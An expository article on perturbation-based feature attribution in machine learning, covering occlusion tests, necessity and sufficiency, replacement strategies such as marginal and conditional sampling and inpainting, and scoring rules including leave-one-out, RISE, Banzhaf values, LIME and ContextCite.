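# Perturbation-based attribution: inferring what a model relies on from changes in its output

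## What a perturbation test is and what it can be asked

Perturbation-based attribution is a family of methods for working out which parts of the input a machine-learning model relies on. An investigator hides, replaces or adds noise to one part of the input, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one. Researchers call the part under test a feature. It may be a patch of an image, a word, a column in a table or a reasoning step, and the same procedure works on the activity inside a neural network. Tests on the input require only the ability to run the model, so outsiders can apply them to commercial systems whose workings they cannot inspect.

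### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus give a standard example in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They had trained a convolutional network, an image classifier that passes a picture through layers of learned filters, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They wanted to know whether it recognised the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings, so they covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability the network gave to the correct class, then moved the square and recorded the probability again. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how moving the square in fixed steps across the whole picture produces a heat map of the areas that matter most to the result.

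One of the photographs shows a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. The network's top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of that label dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded from this and two other photographs that the network was locating the objects. The result for the Pomeranian is clear enough, but three photographs are weak evidence for a general claim about a classifier.

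The test comes down to one subtraction:

s(p) = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x is the original photograph, p is the patch under test, and x′ is a copy of x with p replaced, in this case by flat grey. The function f gives the model output being measured, in this case the probability of the correct class. The leave-one-out score of the patch is s(p). If the probability is 0.9 for the full photograph and 0.3 with the patch covered, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that covering the patch raised the probability, and a score of zero means that covering it made no difference.

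Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the same formula for a single input value set to zero in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They also show that the size of the grey square strongly affects the heat map. Only the larger squares produced maps that concentrated on the main subject. The score therefore depends on the patch and replacement the investigator chose.

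### The method of difference

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning behind perturbation tests to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If an outcome occurs in one of two situations but not the other, and the situations differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause or part of the cause. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning a subtractive counterfactual. People imagine that an event did not happen and consider whether the outcome would still have occurred. Covert and colleagues found 26 published explanation methods that work this way, though few of the papers describing them refer to the philosophy or the psychology.

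Perturbation suits neural networks unusually well. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that a researcher can run a network twice and control everything that differs between the runs, whereas in much of science it is hard to observe the same system with only one thing changed. But a feature usually cannot simply be removed. Most models need a value for every feature, and an image classifier cannot accept a picture with a hole in it, so the researcher has to put something in the feature's place. Covering a dog's face with a grey square, for example, compares the face with the square rather than with nothing.

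A perturbation test can also miss a real cause. The philosopher David Lewis, who built a theory of causation on counterfactuals, noted that an effect does not always counterfactually depend on its cause. Mueller applies this to neural networks, noting that when two causes are each enough to produce an effect, removing only one leaves the effect unchanged.

### Three choices behind every score

Covert and colleagues describe each of the 26 methods by three choices:

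- how the method removes a feature, for instance by overwriting it with a constant or by averaging over values it might have had;
- which behaviour of the model it measures, such as the probability of one class or the error over a whole dataset;
- how it summarises the effects. A model with d features has 2 to the power d subsets that one could keep or remove, far too many to report.

Zeiler and Fergus covered one patch of a photograph at a time with a constant value and measured the probability of the correct class. Several other methods change one of these choices. Prediction difference analysis fills the patch with plausible pixel values estimated from its borders and averages the results. CXPlain measures the model's error against the true label instead of the probability. RISE hides many random sets of patches and scores each patch by the average output when that patch was visible. Shapley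 values, the most common way to summarize the effects of removal, average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

The choices are independent, so any combination gives a runnable method. Covert and colleagues tried 80 combinations, 68 of them new. Two people who choose differently can get different heat maps from the same model and photograph without either making a mistake. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and they want authors to report them along with the scores.

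### Four questions

When removing the dog's face lowers the probability, we might conclude that the face was needed, that the rest of the picture was not enough, that the network depends on dogs' faces in general, or that it used this one. These are different claims, and a case where the output doesn't change shows how much they can differ.

Suppose a language model reads a passage and is asked when a bridge opened. Sentence A gives the year as 1932, and sentence B, further down, gives the same year in different words. The model answers correctly if at least one of these sentences is present and incorrectly if neither is. An investigator deletes sentence A, and the answer stays correct.

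| Question | What would settle it | Answer for sentence A |
|---|---|---|
| Is A necessary here? | Removing A alone and checking whether the answer changes | No, because B still gives the year |
| Is the rest sufficient? | The same run: the answer survives on everything except A | Yes |
| Does the model depend on A at all? | Two inputs that differ only in A and give different answers | Yes: without B, deleting A makes the answer wrong |
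| Did the model use A on this run? | Evidence about the computation itself | The deletion does not show it |

The first two rows state the same fact in two ways. If the answer stays the same when A is replaced, everything else was enough to produce it, given that replacement. To test whether A is sufficient by itself, the investigator keeps A and replaces everything else. In the example, A and B each pass this test, so each is sufficient and no sentence in the passage is necessary.

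In real models too, the most necessary input is evidently not always the most sufficient one. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured the two properties separately on eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, a model read a client profile with 18 fields, recommended one of 13 advisers and named the three fields that had influenced it most. To score a named field's necessity, they changed it to the most different valid value and counted how often the recommendation changed over three runs. To score its sufficiency, they kept that field, masked the other 17 and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. The two scores ranked the three fields differently. The correlation between the rankings lay between 0.18 and 0.35, depending on the model, where 1 would mean an identical order. In a second task, rating the risk of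 prompts, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.87. The exact figures deserve little weight because a ranking of three items is coarse.

Authors also use the words in different senses. In the table, a feature is necessary if removing it changes the output. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) requires more of a necessary set of features. Removing them must lower the output to within a small tolerance of the model's average output when random values replace the entire input. A patch whose removal lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would fail that test if the average were 0.01. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) includes purely statistical versions, in which the necessity of x for y is the share of cases of y that contain x. Computing that share requires only existing records and no perturbation, so on its own it measures association.

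A single changed output shows that a model depends on a feature, provided that nothing else differed between the two runs. Ruling out dependence is much harder, because the output would have to stay the same for every input and every value of the feature. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that a feature is either necessary for at least one input or redundant for the model on every input. Sentence A, for example, is unnecessary in the full passage but becomes necessary once B is removed. Testing only the full passage would give A a score of zero, the same as a sentence about the weather. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) similarly criticises importance scores in general for giving the size of a feature's effect without showing whether the feature acts on its own or whether its context amplifies it, makes it redundant, gates it or reverses its effect.

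Use is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. Three different programs could have produced the answer about the bridge. The first reads from the top and stops at the first sentence that gives the year. The second does the same from the bottom. The third always reads both sentences. On the full passage, the first program uses only A, the second only B, and the third both, but all three give the same output whichever of the sentences are deleted, so deletion can't tell them apart. The investigator could write a false year into A and see which year the program gives, but that shows how the program handles a contradictory passage, and a program that reads both sentences might resolve the conflict either way.

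Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give an example with the same structure. A bank checks the credit score of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. The bank would still have rejected her if she had been a man, because of her score, or if her score had been good, because of her gender. Neither her gender nor her credit was therefore necessary for the decision, but her credit played no part in it because the bank never checked it. A second bank that checked credit first and gender second would reject the same people, but it would have rejected Alice for her score. Urbaniak and colleagues correctly attribute the first bank's decision to her gender by varying her gender while holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. This requires a causal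 model of the bank's procedure, which a list of applicants and decisions does not provide.

Researchers with access to a network's internals can gather more evidence. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) study patterns of activity inside language models that track a concept, such as whether the model knows a certain film. If removing a pattern changes the model's behaviour, they treat the change as evidence that the model uses the pattern. They do not require such a change, because other components may carry the same information. In a second test, they disrupt the network at an earlier stage, restore the pattern at a later one and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. In a Llama model, copying in a pattern that separates known from unknown entities changed behaviour strongly, but both tests of use gave weak results. In a Gemma model, removing the pattern had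 a stronger effect, while copying it in had a weak one.

### What people use the tests for

Perturbation tests serve three main purposes, and the grey-square experiment served all of them. The heat map of the Pomeranian explains one prediction. The comparison of object and background audits the model for reliance on the wrong cue. Zeiler and Fergus also used the square to test another kind of explanation, a technique they had developed that projects an internal layer's activity back onto the picture to show what caused it. When the square covered the region shown in the projection, the activity fell strongly, which they took as validation of the technique.

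A heat map shows which patches were necessary for a prediction under one replacement, not which patches the network used. Strong activity inside the network does not show which patches were necessary either. In the second of the three photographs, the lettering on a car produced the strongest response in the layer under study, but the network's output was most sensitive to the wheel. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) credits attribution and perturbation methods with locating evidence and finding edits that alter a prediction, and adds measurements at successive layers to follow how the evidence comes to control the decision.

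An audit mostly tests whether a model depends on a particular input. If changing only the applicant's gender changes a loan decision, the auditor has shown that the model depends on gender. But if the decision stays the same for one applicant, the auditor has learned little about whether gender affects decisions for others, as Alice's case shows.

A perturbation test can serve as the standard for judging other explanations. Pawar and colleagues used their scores to check the models' own accounts of their decisions. In 57.6% of the adviser recommendations, at least one field missing from the model's account scored higher on necessity than the weakest of the three fields it listed; for sufficiency, the figure was 58.1%. The researchers limit their claim to observable behaviour. This limit matters because a leave-one-out test can reject a true account, as it would if the program that reads from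 the top reported that it took the year from sentence A.

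## Ways of removing a feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so removing one usually means choosing a replacement value. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this occlusion, as opposed to omission, which leaves the feature out.

In image tests, what replaces the removed pixels seems to matter more than other design choices. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, covered growing shares of each photograph's patches in random order and recorded the average probability that a classifier still gave to its original class. When they varied one design choice at a time, the typical spread in this probability was 0.188 across replacements, 0.074 across numbers of patches, 0.055 across networks and 0.037 across patch shapes.

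### Constants and blur

The simplest replacement is a fixed value. For an image, it may be black, grey or the average colour of the training images. For a table, it may be zero or the column's mean. The score is the difference between the original output and the output with that particular value, so it requires only one extra run per feature.

A constant can also give the model information. A green patch could count as evidence for grass, as Du and colleagues point out, and black or grey patches can bias a classifier too. In a loan application, a zero in the income field describes an applicant with no income. A constant can also match the original so closely that it removes nothing, as when a black square covers a black cat. Sarpong and Commey show how much the result depends on the reference value, using a model that multiplies two features, f(x1, x2) = x1 × x2, at the input (1, 1). Replacing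 x1 with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, but replacing it with a reference value of 1 changes nothing, so x1 is assigned no importance.

Replacing a feature with its mean has some theoretical backing. Covert and colleagues show that it gives the same result as averaging the model's output over the feature's possible values, if the features are independent and the model is linear. They acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold together for the complex models people want to explain.

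Whether a model treats a uniform patch as missing information also depends on its training. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 image classifiers trained in different ways. When the average colour covered much of the picture, one classifier lost confidence in the correct class and the other stayed confident. They attribute the difference to the second classifier's training on heavily altered images, which taught it to ignore uninformative patches. Developers can aim for this effect by blanking out random features during training, so that the model learns to treat a blank as a missing value.

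Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. It takes about as little computation as filling the region with a constant, and it tests whether the output depends on the region's fine detail. Covert and colleagues do not count blurring as full removal, because the blurred patch still depends on the pixels it is meant to remove. They note that it fails on large, smooth objects such as mountains. If the output stays the same after blurring, the coarse shape and colour may have been enough to produce it.

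### Noise as a dial

An investigator can also mix random noise into a region, or into the whole picture:

x′ = (1 − α) × image + α × noise

The strength α ranges from 0, which leaves the image intact, to 1, which leaves only noise. Sarpong and Commey generalize this by giving each feature its own setting between its original value and a reference value. Some methods learn these settings for each region.

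At a low strength, the test shows how well the model copes with a slight disturbance. It shows what happens when the content is gone only near full strength. The signal-to-noise ratio falls unevenly as the strength α rises. For a pattern whose contrast equals the standard deviation of the noise at α = 1, the ratio is (1 − α)/α, which is 9 at α = 0.1, 1 at α = 0.5 and about 0.11 at α = 0.9. Even at α = 0.9, a network could still pick out a large pattern where a person might see only static. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, a detector that combines n pixels improves the ratio by a factor of √n. For a pattern of 400 pixels, this raises the ratio at α = 0.9 by a factor of 20, to about 2.2.

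The model's output can also change unevenly as the noise gets stronger. Ancona and colleagues show that the effect of setting an input value to zero equals that value multiplied by the average slope of the output between zero and the original value. Similarly, for a fixed noise pattern, the change in the output at strength α is the sum of the small changes between 0 and α, so it doesn't show what happens beyond α. An output that has not moved at α = 0.3 might collapse at 0.4 or stay the same all the way to 1. A collapse at full strength also doesn't show that mild noise would do any harm.

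The remedy is to test a range of noise strengths and report the output at each one. Because noise is random, each strength also needs several draws. Testing ten strengths with twenty draws each takes 200 runs of the model per patch. Full-strength noise still replaces the patch with new content, which a classifier may respond to as a texture.

SmoothGrad, another explanation technique, also uses noise but removes nothing. It adds weak noise to the entire image many times and averages the gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount:

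score of pixel i = E[ |∂f(x + ε)/∂x_i| ]

Here ε is noise drawn from a normal distribution, and E stands for the average over many draws. Averaging is meant to reduce the speckle that makes ordinary gradient maps hard to read. Sarpong and Commey show that the average without the absolute value is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. A high score means that small changes to the pixel change the output, but not necessarily that removing the pixel's content would lower it. An important feature can still have a gradient near zero if the output has levelled off around the original input.

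### Shuffled and sampled values

An investigator can also replace a feature's value with one from other data instead of inventing one. Permutation importance does this for a whole dataset. As Du and colleagues describe it, the investigator measures a trained model's accuracy on a test set, shuffles one feature's column so that every row receives another row's value, and measures the accuracy again. The drop in accuracy is the feature's importance. The procedure needs one pass through the test set per feature and no retraining. It measures how much the model's overall accuracy depends on each row having its own value for the feature, so it does not explain any single prediction. Shuffling can also produce impossible rows, such as a 20-year-old employee with thirty years of service.

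For one prediction, the equivalent is to replace the removed features many times with values from other rows and average the outputs. Let K be the features that stay and R those that go. Lower-case x stands for the actual values and capital X for values drawn at random. Marginal sampling then gives:

v(K) = E[ f(x_K, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R)

One way to remove features is to replace their values with those from rows sampled from the data, regardless of the remaining features' values. This requires one model run per sampled row. Some methods sample each removed feature separately, which also ignores dependence among the removed features. Others sample uniformly from each feature's full range.

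Conditional sampling draws only values that fit the features that stay:

v(K) = E[ f(x_K, X_R) | X_K = x_K ], with X_R drawn from p(X_R | X_K = x_K)

For the staff database, this means filling in an age that is plausible for someone with thirty years of service. Sarpong and Commey explain that the marginal version measures how the prediction would change if someone set a feature to its reference value, while the conditional version measures how the expected prediction changes once someone observes the feature. The two are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

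Conditional sampling is much harder, since it requires a distribution for every possible combination of known features. Covert and colleagues note that searching the dataset for matching rows works badly with many features or continuous values, because few or no rows match. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact method for linear models with normally distributed inputs, but even then the computation involves every subset of the features, about a million for 20 features.

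### A feature the model never reads

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a model has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and simply returns the first:

f(x1, x2) = x1

In the data, x1 is 1 half the time, and x2 is a near-copy that agrees with x1 in 90% of cases. The set-up comes from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), which leaves the rate of agreement open. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs are:

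| Features kept | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. With x2 known to be 1, marginal sampling still draws x1 as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Conditional sampling draws x1 as 1 in 90% of cases, because x1 and x2 are equal that often.

The Shapley value of x2 averages the effect of adding it first and the effect of adding it after x1. Under marginal sampling both effects are zero, so x2 scores 0 and x1 scores 0.5. Under conditional sampling, adding x2 first raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding it second changes nothing:

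score of x2 = ½ × [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2

The score of x1 falls to 0.3, and x2 receives two-fifths of the credit even though the function doesn't depend on x2. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the same function with x2 as an exact copy of x1, in which case x2 receives half the credit.

With leave-one-out scores, by contrast, removing x2 has no effect under either kind of sampling. Removing x1 lowers the output by 0.5 under marginal sampling. Under conditional sampling it lowers the output by only 0.1, because this method draws replacement values for x1 based on x2, so the only feature the model uses can look almost irrelevant.

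### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Janzing and colleagues regard any credit for x2 as a mistake. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers someone enters into a program. Tall people tend to be heavier, but typing a greater height into a form does not change the number in the weight field. To find out how some inputs affect the output, an investigator should therefore fix them and let the other inputs vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match the fixed values. This method, called marginal sampling, requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world, only the fact that a program's inputs cause its output.

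Janzing and colleagues aimed the argument at SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values. Its creators had defined removal by the conditional formula and used marginal sampling as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues thought marginal sampling should have been the definition, so attempts to "improve" the package with better conditional estimates were misguided.

The main objection to marginal sampling is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1, and a different model returns x1 when the two agree but 5 when they differ. On real data, this model behaves like the first one. At the input (1, 1), replacing x2 by marginal sampling makes the two differ half the time, which raises the average output from 1 to 3. The resulting score of −2 for x2 comes entirely from inputs that could never occur. Conditional sampling gives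 x2 a leave-one-out score of zero.

Covert and colleagues add an argument from probability for conditional sampling. A classifier estimates the probability of a label given all the features, so its prediction with some features withheld should be the probability given only those that remain. Under the laws of probability, the only way to compute this from the model and the true distribution of the data is conditional sampling. The argument is sound if the aim is to measure the information in the features, but an auditor who wants to know which fields a program reads has no reason to accept that aim.

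Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation that is "true to the model", because only changes to fields the bank's model uses can alter the decision. They trained a linear model on data from a lending website and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of score. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score equals the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

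Chen and colleagues' second example concerns explanations that are "true to the data". They used gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, then fitted a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. A biologist would not want to overlook a gene merely because the model used a correlated one instead. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than marginal scores did. But marginal scores could also share credit among correlated genes when the model was one that spreads its weight over them, so part of the problem lay in the choice of model.

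Assigning importance to a feature the model doesn't use can even be useful to an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from four measurements, including waist circumference but not body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance because it correlates with the other measurements. Such scores could similarly reveal that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there are simpler ways to check for correlation.

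The case for marginal sampling is stronger when the goal is to find out whether a model depends on a feature. A nonzero marginal score proves that the function responds to the feature on some inputs, though possibly only unrealistic ones, and a nonzero conditional score doesn't prove this. Common practice has also moved toward marginal sampling. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools use it by default, despite the known problem with unrealistic inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that human analysts in an audit rated scores from independently sampled features the clearest. This variant produces impossible combinations even more often, and the clarity ratings don't measure accuracy.

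*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which divides a feature's total effect on the prediction into a direct part and a part that passes through other features. It requires a causal model of how the features influence one another in the world, which many investigators do not have.

### Inpainting

For images, conditional sampling is done by inpainting, which fills the gap with content that fits the surroundings. Blücher and colleagues compared five replacements. Two of them, the dataset's average colour and a patch from a random training image, ignore the rest of the picture. The other three take it into account: a colour sampled from the picture, a simple routine that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap, and a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content. The diffusion model kept the probability of the original class highest. Patches from training images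 made it fall steeply, even though each was part of a real photograph, because they did not match what was left of the original.

Blücher and colleagues take a high remaining probability as a sign that the classifier's output on the altered picture is reliable. But the probability could also be high because the inpainting put the evidence back. Given a dog's body with the face missing, a good generator will probably paint a dog's face, so a test of whether the classifier needs the face would not have removed it.

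Vision transformers process a picture as a series of patches and can run with some of them left out. Blücher and colleagues found that leaving patches out gave similar results to filling them in with the diffusion model, both in the output and in the network's internal activity. This suggests that the diffusion model was not restoring much of the lost evidence, at least for patches chosen at random. Using the diffusion model adds a lot of computation, though, since every replacement requires running it as well as the classifier.

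### Deletion and retraining

Language models accept texts of any length up to a limit, so an investigator can delete a word or a sentence and run the model on the rest. This takes as little computation as substituting a constant and shows what the model does with the shorter text. But the shorter text may have a different meaning. Deleting "not" reverses a sentence, and deleting the sentence that introduces a person leaves a later "she" without a referent. Everything after the cut also moves to a new position. Decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits, allow another method. When a split concerns the removed feature, the program follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each by the share of training examples that went down it.

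A more drastic method is to train a new model without the feature and compare its error with that of the original. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines the quantity at stake:

importance of j = R(all features except j) − R(all features)

R is the lowest error that any model could achieve with the given features. Removing a feature never lowers R, because an extra feature cannot make the best possible model worse. The increase in R measures what the feature adds to the information in all the others.

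Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs, since the new model never sees a replacement value, but it tests a different model from the original. Suppose the task is to predict x1, and x2 again agrees with x1 in 90% of cases. The original model uses x1 and makes no errors. Shuffling x1 makes that model wrong half the time. A new model retrained without x1 learns to use x2 instead and is wrong only 10% of the time. Shuffling shows that the original model depends completely on x1, which retraining does not show because another model can do fairly well without it.

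Covert and colleagues prove that retraining and conditional sampling give the same predictions if every model is the best possible one for its features. In the dispute over sampling, retraining therefore belongs with the methods that explain the data rather than the model. It requires one full training run per feature, or one per subset of features for methods such as Shapley values. An approximation that takes less computation is to train a single additional model to imitate the original while random features are missing.

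### The size and shape of the region

An image test also requires choosing how much of the image to replace at once. Suppose a classifier recognises zebras only by their stripes, and any small area of stripes is enough. A patch smaller than the zebra leaves some stripes visible wherever it is placed, so the probability never changes and the heat map stays blank. Only a patch large enough to cover all the stripes would show that the classifier relies on them.

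Ancona and colleagues observed a similar effect in a picture of a handwritten zero. They ranked its pixels in two ways, by the effect of removing each one alone and by Integrated Gradients, a method that tracks the output's gradients as the whole picture fades in from a blank one. When they removed pixels in each order, the single-pixel order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had changed it more. Ancona and colleagues suggest that removing one pixel from a group may have little effect while the others remain, even though removing several together lowers the output.

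If a larger patch covers a dog, its collar and part of the sofa, a drop in probability does not show which of them mattered. But larger patches save time. Testing every pixel of a 224 by 224 picture takes 50,176 runs, while testing it in patches of 16 by 16 pixels takes 196. Ancona and colleagues note that methods that also sample several replacements for each patch can take hours for one image.

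The best patch size also depends on the replacement. Blücher and colleagues held the covered share of the picture constant and changed the number of patches. With average colours or pieces of other photographs, a few large patches preserved the original class better than many small ones. Inpainting worked better with small patches, because a small gap is easier to fill convincingly.

Software can also form irregular patches by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour or tracing the outlines of whole objects, so that a patch corresponds to something a person would name. But a grey patch in the exact shape of a dog still shows that a dog was there. Blücher and colleagues found that simple replacements left the original class more probable when patches followed object outlines, which is consistent with the shape revealing the object. Inpainting became less effective, since whole objects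 are hard to fill in from their surroundings. They concluded that tracing object outlines was generally not worth the effort.

For text, the same decision is whether to remove words, sentences or paragraphs. In the passage about the bridge, for example, the answer changes only when a deletion covers both sentences that give the year.

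## From output changes to importance scores

Once an investigator chooses a replacement for removed features, the model gives an output for every combination of features kept and removed. A scoring rule combines these outputs into one importance score per feature. Different rules can give different scores even for a model with only two features. They differ most when features interact, meaning that the effect of removing one feature depends on whether another is still present.

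Suppose an input has two features, x1 and x2, both equal to 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. OR returns 1 if at least one feature equals 1, AND returns 1 only if both do, and XOR returns 1 if exactly one does.

| Features kept | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bridge passage works like OR because either sentence alone is enough to get the right year. It would work like AND if one sentence put the bridge's opening in the same year as a flood and another gave the year of the flood. A double negative resembles XOR because deleting either "not" reverses the meaning and deleting both restores it.

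Let v(K) again be the model's output when only the features in K remain, and let N be the set of all d features.

### Leave-one-out

In this notation, the leave-one-out score is:

score of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

For OR, both scores are 1 − 1 = 0, although removing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0. For AND, both scores are 1 − 0 = 1 and add up to 2, although removing both features lowers the output by only 1. For XOR, both scores are 0 − 1 = −1, although removing both features changes nothing. Leave-one-out scores give the exact effect of removing one feature, but their sum does not predict the effect of removing several.

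Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, apply the rule to language models that answer questions about a text. They hold the model's original answer R fixed and measure how much less probable it becomes without passage i:

score of i = log p(R | question, full text) − log p(R | question, text without i)

The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities because it uses a logarithm. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and a fall from 0.003 to 0.001 both score 1.1, whereas subtraction would give 0.6 and 0.002. Whether two features appear to interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 without two sentences, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. Each sentence adds 0.1 to the probability when the other is absent and 0.2 when it is present, so the two appear to interact. This interaction disappears on the logarithmic scale, because each sentence doubles the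 probability in both cases and so adds the same amount to its logarithm.

The rule takes d + 1 runs, or 101 for a text of 100 sentences, which is a lot of computation with a large model. Liu and colleagues reuse the stored computation for everything before the deleted sentence, which avoids about half the work. They also replace the model with a smaller one from the same family, and they score whole paragraphs first, then score sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most. Together these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster.

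Scoring paragraphs before sentences relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. In examples from a question-answering dataset, the two had a correlation of 0.97. This assumption fails for OR. If both sentences that date the bridge are in the same paragraph, each scores zero while the paragraph scores high. Comparing the paragraph's score with its sentences' scores would therefore reveal the repetition, but only if the repeated sentences are in the same paragraph.

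### Averages over random masks

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that matter jointly, so several methods test a random sample of feature combinations instead. Each combination is called a mask and lists which features to keep.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a 7 by 7 grid and keep each cell with a probability of one half. They enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, soften its edges, shift it by a random distance and darken whatever it does not keep. They then run the classifier on thousands of such pictures and calculate:

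score of i = average of v(K) over the random sets K that contain i

The experiments used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another. Generating the masks from a coarse grid limits the number of possible masks and avoids the erratic outputs that scattered changes to single pixels can cause. In one photograph of sheep, the classifier also detected a cow, and the importance map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

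For OR, keeping x1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1's RISE score is 1. For AND and XOR, the output is 1 half the time when x1 is kept, so x1's score is ½. By symmetry, x2 gets the same scores.

These numbers are hard to interpret because a feature with no effect does not score zero. A third input feature that has no effect on the output would score the average output over all masks, which is ¾ for OR, ¼ for AND and ½ for XOR. For XOR, all three features would then score ½, so the map would not distinguish the two features that determine the output from the one that does not affect it.

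Subtracting the average output when the feature is removed gives the ignored feature a score of zero:

difference for i = average of v(K) with i kept − average of v(K) with i removed

This is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists devised to measure voting power. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE computes only the first term, the mean output when the feature is present. For x1, the difference is 1 − ½ = ½ in OR, ½ − 0 = ½ in AND and ½ − ½ = 0 in XOR. In XOR, adding x1 raises the output by 1 when x2 is absent and lowers it by 1 when x2 is present, so the two effects cancel.

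With a keeping probability of one half, the RISE score equals the average output over all masks plus half the difference. Both versions therefore rank the features identically, and a heat map coloured from lowest to highest score looks the same. The subtraction matters when judging the size of an effect, because a feature the model ignores has a difference of zero but a RISE score equal to the average output.

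### A linear model fitted to random masks

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which summarises the outputs on random masks with a simpler model. For a photograph, the features are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and removing one turns it grey. For a text, they are words. LIME fits a linear function to the outputs:

g(z) = b + a1z1 + … + adzd

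Here zi is 1 if the mask keeps feature i and 0 if the mask removes it. The fitted coefficient ai is the feature's score. The fit minimises the squared gap between g and the model's output, giving more weight to masks that leave the input closer to the original.

Giving all four masks equal weight in the OR example produces g = ¼ + ½z1 + ½z2. This function predicts ¼ with neither feature, ¾ with either one and 1¼ with both, while the true outputs are 0, 1 and 1. Covert and colleagues note that a fit with equal weights always returns the Banzhaf values, so each feature scores ½ for AND and 0 for XOR.

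The weights can change the scores substantially. If the full input gets a weight of 1, each single removal ½ and the double removal ¼, both features score ⅓ for OR, ⅔ for AND and −⅓ for XOR. Each of these is closer to the leave-one-out score. Covert and colleagues show that if only the full input and the single removals get any weight, the coefficients are exactly the leave-one-out scores. Two LIME maps of the same prediction can therefore differ because they were made with different weights.

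Unlike the other rules, LIME lets a reader check how well the linear function fits. With equal weights, the function accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the outputs for OR and AND, and for none of it in XOR. A reader who sees XOR's two zero scores alongside this lack of fit can tell that the linear function has failed. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the fit for this reason. They also note that no fit of this kind can capture some behaviour, such as that of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because removing patches does not test for an overall tint.

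To keep explanations short, LIME also limits how many features get a nonzero score, for instance to ten patches of a photograph. A feature can therefore score zero even if it has some effect. A short list can still reveal that a model relies on the wrong features. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The influential words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

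*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the approach to passages given to a language model. The method splits the text into sentences and draws random subsets of them, with every subset equally likely. For each subset, it deletes the other sentences and calculates the probability p that the model would produce its original response. It then converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which suits a linear fit better because it has no upper or lower limit. Finally, it fits a linear function to these values, and the function's coefficients are the sentences' scores.

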